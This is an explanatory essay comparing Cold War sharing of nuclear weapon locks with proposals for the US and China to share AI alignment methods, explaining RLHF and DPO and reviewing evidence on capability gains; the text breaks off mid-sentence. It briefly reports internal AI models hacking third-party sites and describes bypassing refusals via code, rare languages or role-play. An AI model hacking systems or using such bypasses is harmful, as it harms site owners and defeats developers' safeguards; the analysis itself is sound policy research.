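# Sharing Nuclear Safety Devices and Sharing AI Alignment Techniques: Where the Comparison Fails

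## The proposal to share AI safety methods as nuclear safety devices were shared

During and after the Cold War, the United States gave several other nuclear powers, including its main adversary, the Soviet Union, technology to prevent nuclear weapons from being detonated by accident or without authorization. Some officials and scholars now treat that history as a model for artificial intelligence. They reason that if a government could help an enemy secure its warheads, it could also help a rival, usually China, build AI systems that behave as their developers intend.

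Washington and Beijing have started talking about AI risk but have made little progress. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, and the two governments then agreed to set up a dialogue on AI. A second summit, in Washington in September, ended without a formal AI agreement. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that US officials had announced plans for an incident line on AI risk before that summit. People who argue that either country should also share its AI safety techniques with the other give the nuclear precedent as one of their main reasons.

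### The devices and the methods

Four kinds of nuclear safety technology are relevant here. A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that prevents anyone without the right code from arming a nuclear weapon. An environmental sensing device (ESD) guards more against accidents than theft, by blocking arming until its sensors register the conditions of a real flight or drop. A warhead in a burning truck would not meet those conditions. Warhead storage monitoring uses cameras, seals, sensors and inventory records to show a custodian whether someone has moved or tampered with a stored weapon. A reactor safety upgrade is an improvement to a civil power plant, such as better emergency cooling or fire protection, that makes a meltdown less likely.

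A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model produces useful output. Engineers don't write the model's behavior line by line, so they can't check it that way. An alignment technique is any method for making such a model behave as its developers intend. The most familiar kind is preference training, in which people or other models choose the better of two answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the sort of answer they prefer. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

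Other safety methods examine a model or protect it. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as discovering a new pathogen or evading its human operator's control. Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model produces its output by studying its internal numbers. Weight security protects the file of weights against theft and tampering, which matters because anyone who copies the file has the model. It is the only AI method on this list with an obvious nuclear counterpart, the guarded vault.

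### The case for sharing

Harold Agnew, a physicist who pressed for locks on American nuclear weapons around 1960 and later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, had already applied this reasoning to nuclear weapons. He held that the United States should help any new nuclear state keep its weapons safe. Disapproving of another country's weapons is a poor reason to withhold locks for them, because an accidental detonation or a rogue launch could do harm far beyond the country responsible and could start a war. A safeguard on an enemy's weapon therefore also protects the country that supplies it.

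Jason Matheny applied the idea to AI, calling for a "Permissive Action Link for AI." CSET's *AI War Games and the Challenge of China* describes Matheny as the founding director of CSET, a Georgetown University research center on security and technology, and as a commissioner on the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise the government. The commission made a related recommendation in the chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* of its 2021 final report. It told the government to "double down" on features that stop unauthorized people from using an autonomous weapon or reprogramming it by changing its key parameters. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose 2024 study *Keep Your Enemies Safer* compares several nuclear transfers, reports that the commission also wanted the United States to share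 such features with Russia and China. The commissioners worried about other countries' weapons because they saw little evidence that America's competitors had equally rigorous procedures for designing them responsibly.

The commission's recommendation is narrower than it may sound. A PAL for AI, in the commission's sense, would control who can use a weapon, but it would not affect whether the AI inside does what its authorized user wants. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point draws roughly the right distinction. It describes nuclear security as a matter of controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties, while AI safety also requires controlling a system that might outwit its makers. The essay finds no nuclear equivalent of that second problem.

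More recent proposals address the AI system itself. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues for "AI safety in parallel." Each country works on safety for its own reasons, whatever the other does, and the two trade limited information about emerging threats and ways to detect and mitigate dangerous capabilities. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* adopts the same framework and includes alignment and techniques for keeping models inside safe environments among the practices to exchange.

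The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, goes further in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), urging both countries to commit to publishing their latest research on alignment and control. It argues that such techniques give no country or company a lasting competitive advantage, and that keeping the best one secret only raises the risk that someone else will build a model nobody can control. It thinks publication might be worthwhile even if China shared nothing in return, because Chinese developers could build the American methods into their open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and retrain, spreading the benefit to wherever those models are used.

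Recent accidents have made this argument more persuasive. The Center for American Progress recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked third-party sites. It suggested that American officials begin the September talks with a technical briefing on one of these incidents, the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, and take questions from the Chinese side. It also suspects that the Chinese government worries less about its own laboratories than about an American one rushing out a model under pressure from investors. Accounts of nuclear sharing usually describe a careful country helping a careless one. In AI it isn't obvious which country is the careful one, and Sheehan adds that the next breakthrough in safety may well come from China.

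*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives the most careful account of when a country that leads in a technology should share it. The leader may share some of the technology unilaterally, the paper argues, if doing so serves its own interests and is technically feasible. The paper's example is the United States sharing basic PAL designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, when both sides could see the benefit of preventing accidental escalation and the devices were still simple enough to explain without compromising weapon secrets. Its AI counterpart to PALs is a technique that reliably makes a system less likely to copy and improve itself without human approval. According to the paper, a state could share that too if doing so lowered global risk overall and revealed nothing sensitive. Meeting those two conditions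 is most of the difficulty.

The nuclear comparison is also applied to a separate concern, crises between governments. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) describes the danger that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation, leaving Washington or Beijing minutes to decide how to interpret it. A shared alignment technique would do little to help an official in that position.

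### A mixed nuclear record

People who cite the precedent tend to have the Soviet case in mind. The United States also shared nuclear safety and security technology with Russia, Britain and France, but it withheld key devices from China and Pakistan, and those refusals are equally part of the precedent.

Arms Control Wonk's blog post *No PALs For Paks* (2007) quotes a newspaper report by David Sanger and William Broad on the American debate over giving Pakistan PALs. They found that the Bush administration considered doing so after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but decided that it could not, even though the United States had earlier helped France and Russia.

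U.S. cooperation with China covered civil but not military nuclear technology. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, the former Los Alamos director Siegfried Hecker (2026) recalls that the political opening of the early 1970s led to cooperation on nuclear science, nuclear power, and civil nuclear safety and security. Strategic competition has since derailed official engagement even on nuclear security, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), a nonprofit. In July 2026, NTI was still holding expert meetings at a nuclear security center outside Beijing that the two countries had opened together ten years before.

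*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how writers on AI use nuclear history, summarizes Ding's view that complexity and trust explain why countries shared nuclear safety technology in some cases and refused in others. The more complex the technology, the more closely the two sides must work together to transfer it, and the more each risks exposing. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) emphasizes earlier contact. A history of engagement helped the Americans and the Soviets cooperate, while the lack of one hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances there tended to favor sharing.

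RAND's cautious advice for AI follows from that reading. The United States should get to know Chinese experts now so that cooperation is possible later, but for now it may do better to avoid technical matters and discuss risk management protocols or incident reporting. This is slightly odd advice to draw from the PAL precedent, because a PAL is itself a technical device.

Ding's study leaves it to future research to apply its findings to other technologies. Anyone who cites it in favor of sharing alignment techniques has to do that work, which means asking which facts about coded locks might not hold for training methods.

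### What the argument takes for granted

For a simple lock in the early 1960s, the case for sharing was close to self-evident. It rested on conditions that hardly needed stating at the time. Moved to AI, the argument needs all of these:

1. The safeguard is separable, so that the giver can hand it over without making the recipient's system more powerful.
2. The giver can steer its spread, and has some say over who gets it and when.
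3. Somebody has the authority to release it.
4. The recipient can trust the safeguard and test it.
5. The recipient will not respond by taking more risk.

The most open disagreement is over whether safety research can be separated from capability research. The workshop proceedings *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) state that performance and safety are different research streams, so rivals can coordinate on safety while limiting access to performance research. As evidence, the proceedings note that commercial laboratories often publish their safety evaluations freely. RAND takes nearly the opposite view, that many technologies for making AI safer can also make it more capable. For example, a test that measures a model's skill at cyberattacks could help a developer train that skill into the model. Bucknall and colleagues call performance gains that accompany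 safety improvements "capability externalities" and name RLHF as an instance.

Sheehan in effect gives up strict separability and asks only that a technique add much more safety than capability. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, he writes, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. This seems sensible but is hard to apply, because there is no agreed unit for "percent safer" and how much the 2 percent matters depends on how close the race is. PALs did not raise this problem, since a lock adds nothing to a bomb's yield.

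The security commission warned in the same chapter that AI algorithms are open-source, dual-use and "inherently transmissible," which makes their spread hard to control. RAND considers the related objection that Chinese researchers will eventually discover most American technical secrets anyway. It partly agrees, but replies that a lead of even a few months could matter if progress speeds up. If a rival is about to discover a safety method, sharing it gives up little advantage but also adds little safety.

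The authority to share nuclear safety devices was clear because a government owned both the weapon and the secret. Private companies have the leading role in AI, as the Modern War Institute essay stresses, so if two presidents promised to publish alignment research, much of the work covered would not belong to either government.

The advocates mostly play down trust. Sheehan calls it unrealistic between superpowers and unnecessary, because a serious conversation tends to reveal whether the other side understands a risk, whatever it promises. The Center for American Progress thinks self-interest is enough. Both may be right about talking, but installing something that a rival helped to build requires more trust. Bucknall and colleagues list, among the dangers of cooperation, the possibility that one party could plant a backdoor, a hidden means of access, in jointly developed infrastructure.

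The last premise concerns how the recipient will behave once it has the technology. RAND compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, and says it could also help Chinese organizations "drive faster and more dangerously." American officials similarly feared that better control over launch might encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. In AI, the worry is that a general might trust a somewhat safer but still unreliable model enough to put it into a weapon system, where its next failure could set off a crisis.

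## How a weapon lock and preference training each change the system they are added to

An American nuclear weapon goes off when a pulse of electricity fires the detonators in a layer of chemical explosive, which crushes the nuclear core. A series of switches stands between the power supply and the detonators, and all of them must close before the weapon can fire. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, compares this arrangement to a blocking valve in a water line. Permissive action links and environmental sensing devices are additional switches in the series. They block current without changing the explosive or the core.

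Crews kept the nuclear material for the first American bombs in a separate capsule and inserted it late, often on board the aircraft, so a bomb in storage couldn't produce a nuclear explosion whatever happened to it. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, by Plummer and Greenwood, gives the example of a bomber that crashed near Albuquerque in 1950 carrying a bomb whose nuclear material was kept separate. Inserting the capsule took time, and as the Cold War grew tenser the armed forces wanted weapons they could use at once. In the mid-1950s designers began sealing the nuclear material inside the explosive at the factory, so weapons were then stored complete.

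### Switches in the arming line

The ESD came first. In January 1958 an Air Force safety group reviewed the W49, a warhead for the country's first ballistic missiles, and wrote that anyone who knew the circuits could set it off with a little equipment and time. The group was content to rely on guards. Stevens, who had briefed the group, recalls that his supervisor, Bob Peurifoy, immediately had him take two switches then in development for a bomb and fit them into one of the warhead's arming lines. The switches would close only under the forces of flight, so a soldier handling the warhead on the ground could no longer complete that line by mistake.

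The Army objected to the first design. Its switches closed during re-entry, when the Army's own arming equipment was also working, and an Army officer argued that they might interfere with it. Sandia reversed the switches so that they closed during launch instead, but Stevens says the Army never accepted that they were needed. The dispute illustrates how a safety device can make a weapon less reliable. An extra switch doesn't reduce yield or range, but if it sticks open the weapon is a dud, which matters to the people who have to rely on it.

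Sandia later designed one small switch, the MC-1107, for most of the stockpile. It was hard to make, because the diameter of its piston had to be accurate to within 20 millionths of an inch, but much easier to add to a weapon. Sandia planned kits that military crews in Europe would install in finished warheads without redesigning anything behind the switch, which made it about as separable from the weapon as a safety device can be.

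The PAL grew out of a gap in this scheme. Soldiers carry a demolition charge to its target and leave it there, so it never makes a flight that an ESD could detect. Donald Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, had invented a switch that closed when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon, and these pulses could replace the missing flight. Harold Agnew heard about the switch at a routine briefing in 1960. That December he toured NATO bases with members of Congress, who came home critical of how loosely the United States controlled its weapons there. Agnew realized that a coded switch could also prevent someone in possession of a weapon from using it.

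In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for American nuclear weapons assigned to support NATO. The first type, later named Category A, was an electromechanical switch inside the warhead, with a cable running to a connector that a crew could reach. The crew plugged in a portable controller and entered a four-digit number while the missile was still on the ground. Only the right number let the arming circuit close. Once unlocked, the warhead had the same yield and the missile the same range as without the lock. Stevens reports that Air Force units could get installation kits about seven months after the kits were funded, which suggests that the designers had to change very little of the weapon.

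PALs and ESDs are electrically alike, since both are switches that normally stay open, but Sandia insisted on keeping them independent because they should close at different times. The safety switch in an ESD should close as late as possible, once the weapon is irrevocably on its way. The lock switch in a PAL should close soon after a valid order arrives, so that the weapon is ready. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) calls use control and safety "inseparable," which is compatible with Sandia's position. The department was asking reviewers to check every lock design against the safety requirements, and a lock can pass that check while remaining physically separate from the safety switch.

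### Protection built into the weapon

A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values. A thief who could try one every second would get through all of them in under three hours, so the Category A switch depended on guards to limit how long a thief had. Later versions dealt with this directly. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997) lists five categories of PAL:

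| Category | Code | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| A | One code, four digits | Coded switch in place of a mechanical combination lock |
| B | One code, four digits | Aircrew could enter the code from the cockpit; later versions limited the number of tries |
| C | One code, six digits | Limited tries, then lockout |
| D | Several codes, six digits | Limited tries, with more than one code per weapon |
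| F | Several codes, twelve digits | A million times as many possible values as a six-digit code |

The limit on tries probably matters more than the extra digits, because it defeats guessing even when the code is short. But it doesn't stop a thief who ignores the code and wires around the switch, so designers buried later PALs deeper in the weapon and surrounded the critical parts with a protective skin. The Department of Defense describes "active protection systems" that can detect tampering and disable critical parts of the warhead. In Category D and F weapons, too many wrong codes or an attempt to bypass the lock could leave the weapon useless until it went back to the factory.

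A lock that can ruin a warhead is no longer a simple addition, because the lock's designer has to know which parts to disable and how to reach them, and the warhead's designer has to leave room for the lock.

Accident protection followed the same pattern. According to Plummer and Greenwood, engineers in the 1950s had partly counted, with no technical basis, on a fire to make a weapon safe by melting its solder and breaking its circuits. But a burning circuit board can just as easily create a new path for the current, and it turned out that a fire could fairly easily put 28 volts across the terminals of a safety switch.

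The replacement was a system that made a weapon's behavior in a fire predictable. Designers put the parts needed for detonation inside a barrier that blocks outside energy. A strong link, which is a rugged mechanical switch, usually opens a path through the barrier only after receiving a pattern of 24 signals in the right order. In most designs, one wrong signal locks the switch permanently. Strong links and PALs both respond to codes, but a strong link's pattern protects against stray current and doesn't need to be secret. Most weapons with this system have two strong links of different types. In the first generation, one responded to a signal of human intent and the other to the weapon's trajectory.

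No barrier survives every fire, so designers also include a weak link, a part that fails early in a fire and that the weapon can't detonate without. It is often a capacitor made of materials with a low melting point, which should melt before the fire is hot enough to destroy the barrier. This works only if both parts get hot together, so the weapon's safety also depends on its layout. In the first generation, the parts weren't always close enough, and a local hot spot could compromise the strong link while the capacitor still worked.

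A later version from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory rotates a small explosive pellet out of line, which leaves a gap between the detonator and the main charge. This makes the safety device part of the explosive train itself. Such devices were difficult to fit to old weapons. When Plummer and Greenwood wrote in 1998, the oldest weapons in the stockpile had no strong links of this kind and little or no space for them, and engineers were trying to shrink the firing systems to make room.

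The aircraft could also be an obstacle. Stevens describes the B61-5 bomb, which had two detonation safety features. One needed a special signal in flight, but the aging F-4 fighters that carried the bomb for NATO had no equipment to send it. Stevens wanted the loading crew to send the signal on the ground when they entered the PAL code. The Air Force chose instead to bypass the feature on loaded aircraft, so bombs on peacetime alert had only one of the two features active.

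Insensitive high explosive is a material rather than a device. It replaces the more sensitive chemical explosive around the core, and a crash or fire is very unlikely to set it off. The usual compound, TATB, stays stable above 260°C. According to *Department of Energy and Department of Defense Insensitive High Explosives and Propellants*, the Navy tested TATB for conventional weapons in the 1950s and rejected it as a main charge because it was weaker than TNT and workers had to press it and then machine it to shape. Nuclear designers became interested in it as a replacement for sensitive explosives based on HMX, a more powerful compound. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory published its first report on TATB in 1975, and the compound later became widely used in nuclear weapons.

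A designer who changes a warhead's explosive has to change other parts of it too. A weaker explosive has to be thicker to crush the core equally hard, which makes the warhead bulkier and heavier for a missile to carry. Plummer and Greenwood mention a paste explosive that would have changed the nuclear package substantially. Once the United States had stopped underground nuclear tests, the weapon laboratories declined to certify changes of that size, and the idea was abandoned.

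None of these features made a weapon more powerful, and insensitive explosive made it slightly less powerful for its weight. In that sense, nuclear safety stayed separable from capability. But the more closely a device was integrated into the weapon, the more of the weapon's design an engineer had to reveal to explain it. A sketch of the arming circuit is enough to explain a Category A switch. To explain the explosive pellet, an American engineer would have to show how the detonators and main charge fit together, and that knowledge could improve a recipient's bombs. This is partly why the more integrated devices were harder to share.

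### Preference training, step by step

An AI model uses the same set of weights to assign a probability to every possible answer to any prompt, so it has no equivalent of a weapon's arming line for a lock to interrupt. Preference training adjusts those weights, and RLHF, one form of it, does so in three stages.

Developers begin by collecting comparisons. They give the model a prompt, take two of its answers and ask a person which is better. They record the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but usually no explanation of the choice.

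They then train a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a number. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, named for the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person will choose A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Suppose A has a reward of 1.2 and B a reward of 0.2. The gap is 1, and the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Only the gap counts, so rewards of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same prediction. To fit the reward model, developers adjust it until it makes the following loss as small as possible, added up over all the comparisons:

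loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

If the person chose A, that comparison adds 0.31 to the loss. If the person chose B, it adds 1.31, because the prediction was poor. If 73 out of 100 people prefer A, a gap of about 1 between the rewards gives the smallest total loss. The rewards therefore reflect the size of the majority as well as which answer it prefers.

In the last stage developers train the original model to produce answers with high rewards. They can't simply maximize the reward, because a reward model is reliable only for answers that resemble the ones in its training data. Pushed hard enough, the model being trained will drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

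maximize: average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. The number β sets how heavily that movement counts. The best possible solution has a simple form:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The starting model gives the better answer 20% of the time and the worse one 80% of the time. The better answer has a reward of 1, the worse one has a reward of 0, and β is 0.5. The better answer's weight is 0.2 × exp(1/0.5), or about 1.48, and the worse one's is 0.8 × exp(0/0.5), or 0.8. The weights total about 2.28, so training raises the better answer's probability from 20% to 1.48/2.28, or about 65%.

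The penalty keeps the solution at 65%. A model that always gave the better answer would earn the full reward, but after subtracting the penalty it would score about 0.195 on the objective, slightly worse than the 0.2 that the unchanged model scores. The 65% solution scores 0.41. With a β of 0.1, the model would give the better answer more than 99.9% of the time, and with a β of 5, only 23% of the time.

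Nobody calculates Z for a real model, because there are too many possible answers to add up. Developers approximate the solution with reinforcement learning. The model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and each round of training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the reward model. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, explain its appeal: developers train directly on the preference pairs and avoid the instability of reinforcement learning. The trick is to run the solution above backwards. If the new probability depends on the reward, then the reward equals β times the logarithm of new probability over old, plus a term that is the same for both answers to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between rewards, so that term cancels out. What remains is a loss that contains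 nothing except the two models' probabilities:

loss = −log σ( β log[new(chosen) / old(chosen)] − β log[new(rejected) / old(rejected)] )

Here σ(x) is short for 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The two-answer example shows that this works. The better answer went from 20% to 65%, and half the logarithm of 65/20 is 0.59. The worse answer went from 80% to 35%, and half the logarithm of 35/80 is −0.41. The difference is 1, which matches the original reward gap.

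A Category A switch either completes a circuit or leaves it broken, and the rest of the weapon is the same in both cases. Preference training changes how likely a model is to give each answer, and in the example the worse answer still comes up about a third of the time. The training adds no separate component that an engineer could identify or remove afterwards. Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, training on one kind of question can change its answers to another, and may also raise or lower its general skill.

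### The same algorithm with different labels

The rewards in the formulas come from whoever judged the comparisons, and the formulas have no term for safety. The table uses the worked example's numbers and changes only what the judges were told to look for.

| What the judges reward | Better answer | Worse answer | Better answer before | Better answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a harmful request | Declines to explain how to grow a dangerous virus | Gives the instructions | 20% | 65% |
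| Writes correct code | A function that passes its tests | A function that crashes | 20% | 65% |
| Follows state doctrine | The government's account of a protest | An account that contradicts it | 20% | 65% |

A developer would run the same program in all three cases, with the same loss and the same β, and change only the data file. With the first file the method is a safeguard, with the second it makes the model better at a valuable job, and with the third it makes the model a tool for censorship. RAND makes a similar point about politics, that RLHF can train a model toward freedom and equality or, just as well, toward Chinese Communist Party ideology.

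PALs and preference training are alike in that neither makes its owner's purposes any better. Anyone with the code can unlock a PAL, and a dictator's warheads can have excellent locks. But a PAL can only prevent a weapon from being used, while preference training can push a model toward nearly anything that a judge can recognize when comparing two answers, including skills that the recipient would want for military or commercial reasons.

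So it matters what "sharing RLHF" means. If an American laboratory shared a set of preference comparisons about refusing to help with biological weapons, it would be giving the recipient something fairly close to a lock. A better way of running the training would be a general tool for shaping models, and the recipient would choose what to use it for.

### Post-training in 2025 and 2026

Post-training is everything developers do to a model after its first, very long round of training on text. Human comparisons are now only one part of it, and many developers also use written principles. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares two answers against a written list of principles and picks the one that fits better. Its choices then serve as preference data in place of a person's. Developers can therefore change what the training rewards by editing the principles.

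Training can also use a reward based on automatic checks. A computer can run a program the model has written against a set of tests, or compare the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer. A correct result scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and this score replaces r in the objective. Some developers then reduce or remove the penalty for drifting, because a set of tests is harder to exploit than a reward model.

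Training for capability and training for safety change the same model, often in the same stage. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025, this way. It used automatic checks for mathematics and code, and reward models fitted to preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. This process produced no separate safety device that DeepSeek could have given to someone else.

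Safety behavior may still be more separate inside the model than the training process suggests. Hu and colleagues studied two older open-weight models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct. In the first 11 layers of each, they disabled the tenth of attention heads (small components that carry information from one part of a text to another) most closely linked to reasoning. A simple classifier reading the model's internal state could then no longer tell true answers to reasoning questions from false ones, but it could still tell safe answers from unsafe ones almost perfectly. They conclude that refusals rest on surface patterns and hardly draw on reasoning.

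The evidence for this is suggestive but not decisive. Before the change, the classifier scored only a little over 60% on the reasoning questions even in the later layers, so the drop to chance was small. A classifier also measures what information a model contains, which isn't quite the same as why the model refuses, though Hu and colleagues report that ordinary benchmarks supported the same conclusion.

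If they are right, refusal in these models resembles an early PAL in that it is fairly separate from the rest of the system and easy to get around. An attacker can put a harmful request into code, a rare language or role-play, much as a thief might wire around a switch. The researchers built the protection in more deeply by training the model to write out its reasoning about a request before answering. Averaged over many kinds of attack, Llama-2-7B produced harmful content in about 26% of responses after ordinary safety training and in less than 8% after training with written reasoning.

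Weapon designers put the lock inside the warhead, much as developers train a model's reasoning for safety, but the lock is not in the part that produces the yield. Reasoning is a large part of what makes a model capable, so a developer who learns to train it well for safety has learned something useful for other work.

The last step of the method shows this. Hu and colleagues found that in about 15% of the remaining failures, sound reasoning led to an unsafe answer or faulty reasoning led to a safe one. They had a second model score the reasoning and the answer separately for harmfulness, then ran DPO on each part, giving more weight to the part where the scores of the chosen and rejected responses differed more. If the reasoning scores differ by 1 point and the answer scores by 3, the reasoning gets a quarter of the weight and the answer three quarters. This calculation doesn't require the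 scores to measure harm. A developer could have the second model grade mathematical proofs for errors instead, and use the same procedure to train a model that is better at mathematics.

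## How much capability comes with safety training

A PAL's design shows that it adds nothing to a warhead's yield. The formulas for preference training show that it could make a model more capable, but researchers have to measure whether it does when developers use it for safety. Their results since 2021 range from a modest gain to the loss of two thirds of a model's reasoning score.

Some of this disagreement comes from the word "capable," which people use in three different senses. A model can gain knowledge or reason better. It can become easier to use, so that a plain question gets an answer that once required a careful prompt. It can also become easier to sell, because it follows instructions and rarely embarrasses the company that runs it. A government considering whether to give a rival a safety method should worry about these to different degrees. Better reasoning could be used directly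 in weapons research. Ease of use mostly helps unskilled users, since experts could already get the same answers. A model that is easier to sell brings in money to develop the next one.

### The first preference-trained assistants

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a model that had only learned to continue text from the internet, into an assistant called InstructGPT. Forty contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's own attempts. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out OpenAI's models. The company trained versions with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Raters preferred the smallest version's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. They preferred the largest version's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

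The raters were judging how well an answer served a customer, which is mostly a measure of fitness for sale, so their preference does not show a hundredfold jump in capability. The researchers also gave GPT-3 a prompt with a few examples of good answers, and InstructGPT's share of wins fell to 71%. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the gap between the two models shrinks from about 1.7 to about 0.9, so a user could have gotten roughly half of the advantage by writing a better prompt for GPT-3.

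The training lowered scores on standard tests of reading comprehension, commonsense sentence completion and translation from French, a loss Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax." They recovered most of it by mixing some of the original text-prediction training back in, but reading comprehension and translation stayed below GPT-3's level. On tasks that required the model to stick to a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This improvement has more to do with reliability than with knowledge.

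Training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day), less than 2% of the 3,640 that GPT-3 itself had taken. A laboratory that already owned GPT-3 could therefore make it far more useful with little additional computing. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, investing more in alignment was more cost-effective than training a larger model.

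InstructGPT is weaker evidence about safety than its reputation suggests. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but when prompted to be toxic, its answers were much more toxic than GPT-3's. The training had made the model more obedient, so its safety depended on what the user asked for.

Anthropic's 2022 study, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did train for safety. Bai, Jones and colleagues collected two sets of comparisons. In one, people asked for help and picked the more helpful answer. In the other, people tried to provoke the model into bad behavior and marked the more harmful answer. The researchers trained models of up to 52 billion parameters on both sets and tested them on seven benchmarks of knowledge, language and common sense.

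Small models scored much worse after training. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters scored better, but only when the prompt contained a question by itself. When it also contained worked examples, they scored the same as before training. This suggests that training taught the larger models what a question was asking for, which the examples could teach just as well. If training had added knowledge, their scores should have improved with the examples too.

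The same thing happened with programming. The researchers gave models that already wrote Python the ordinary preference training, which contained almost no code. The 52-billion-parameter model then solved more programming problems, whether it had one attempt or a hundred. But the version without this training did slightly better than the trained one if the prompt included a couple of code examples.

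Bai and colleagues answered the question of whether alignment compromises capability with an "almost-categorical no". An earlier Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), had likewise found that modest interventions did not harm large models. Bai and colleagues note that all the human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models and so may have suited large models best, which could confound their results. They also argue, without measuring it, that models trained this way are easier to deploy, so companies have little reason to release any other kind. The industry has since behaved as if this were true.

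A reward model trained only on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons does much worse than chance at picking the less harmful answer, and one trained only on the harmlessness comparisons does much worse than chance at picking the more helpful answer. The training that makes an assistant worth paying for is therefore largely distinct from the training that teaches it to refuse, even though Anthropic used the same algorithm for both.

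### The dispute over RLHF and the AI boom

If RLHF mainly makes models fit for sale, the safety researchers who developed it may have helped start the race that worried them. This criticism became more common after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Critics argue that a usable chatbot attracted customers and investors, whose money then sped up the development of dangerous capabilities.

Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, replied in January 2023 with *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, which starts with why he took up the work in 2017. In his view, the simplest plausible way to align an AI is to have people judge its actions by their likely consequences and train it to act in ways they would rate highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because consequences are hard to judge and a model might behave well until it could do harm too fast for anyone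 to correct. But the more ambitious remedies also rely on learning from expensive human judgments, so researchers had to get the basic method working before they could study its failures.

Christiano thinks the commercial effect of developing RLHF was small. He argues that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that other people would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. Holding it back might also have caused problems later, because companies would have underestimated their models for longer and then caught up abruptly. But he doesn't defend all work on RLHF, and he warns readers against treating progress in RLHF as progress in alignment.

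Commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued over the size of the effect. One thought it "isn't that crazy" to trace $10 billion of investment to ChatGPT. The same exchange included a guess that AI investment in 2023 totaled between $200 billion and $500 billion, which would make ChatGPT's share 2% to 5%. Another view was that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were much weaker.

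One commenter on Christiano's post defends the claim that someone else would have applied RLHF to language models. John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, was a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, so he would probably have tried something similar anyway. The commenter concedes that most research meant to build on RLHF didn't work well with GPT-3. That weakens the case for starting early, because the safety benefits Christiano hoped for had to wait for stronger models.

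OpenAI's data somewhat weaken Christiano's argument about imitation. About 73% of the time, raters preferred InstructGPT to a baseline trained only to imitate the contractors' answers, which is a large margin for a commercial product. His argument that others would have developed RLHF anyway is stronger, and it suggests that safety researchers brought RLHF forward by a year or two at most. Nobody can measure this properly, because we can't observe what would have happened without them. Still, RLHF helped create a mass market for large models while barely changing their scores on knowledge tests, so unchanged test scores are a poor reason to clear a safety method for release.

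### Safety benchmarks that track capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether stronger models automatically score better on what researchers describe as safety tests. If they do, a company can train a bigger model and advertise the result as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to.

To answer this they needed a single number for capability. They took 26 chat models and their scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks of mathematics, logic, medicine, common sense and similar subjects. They rescaled each benchmark so that its scores had an average of 0 and a variance of 1, which keeps a test with widely spread scores from dominating. Then they used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most:

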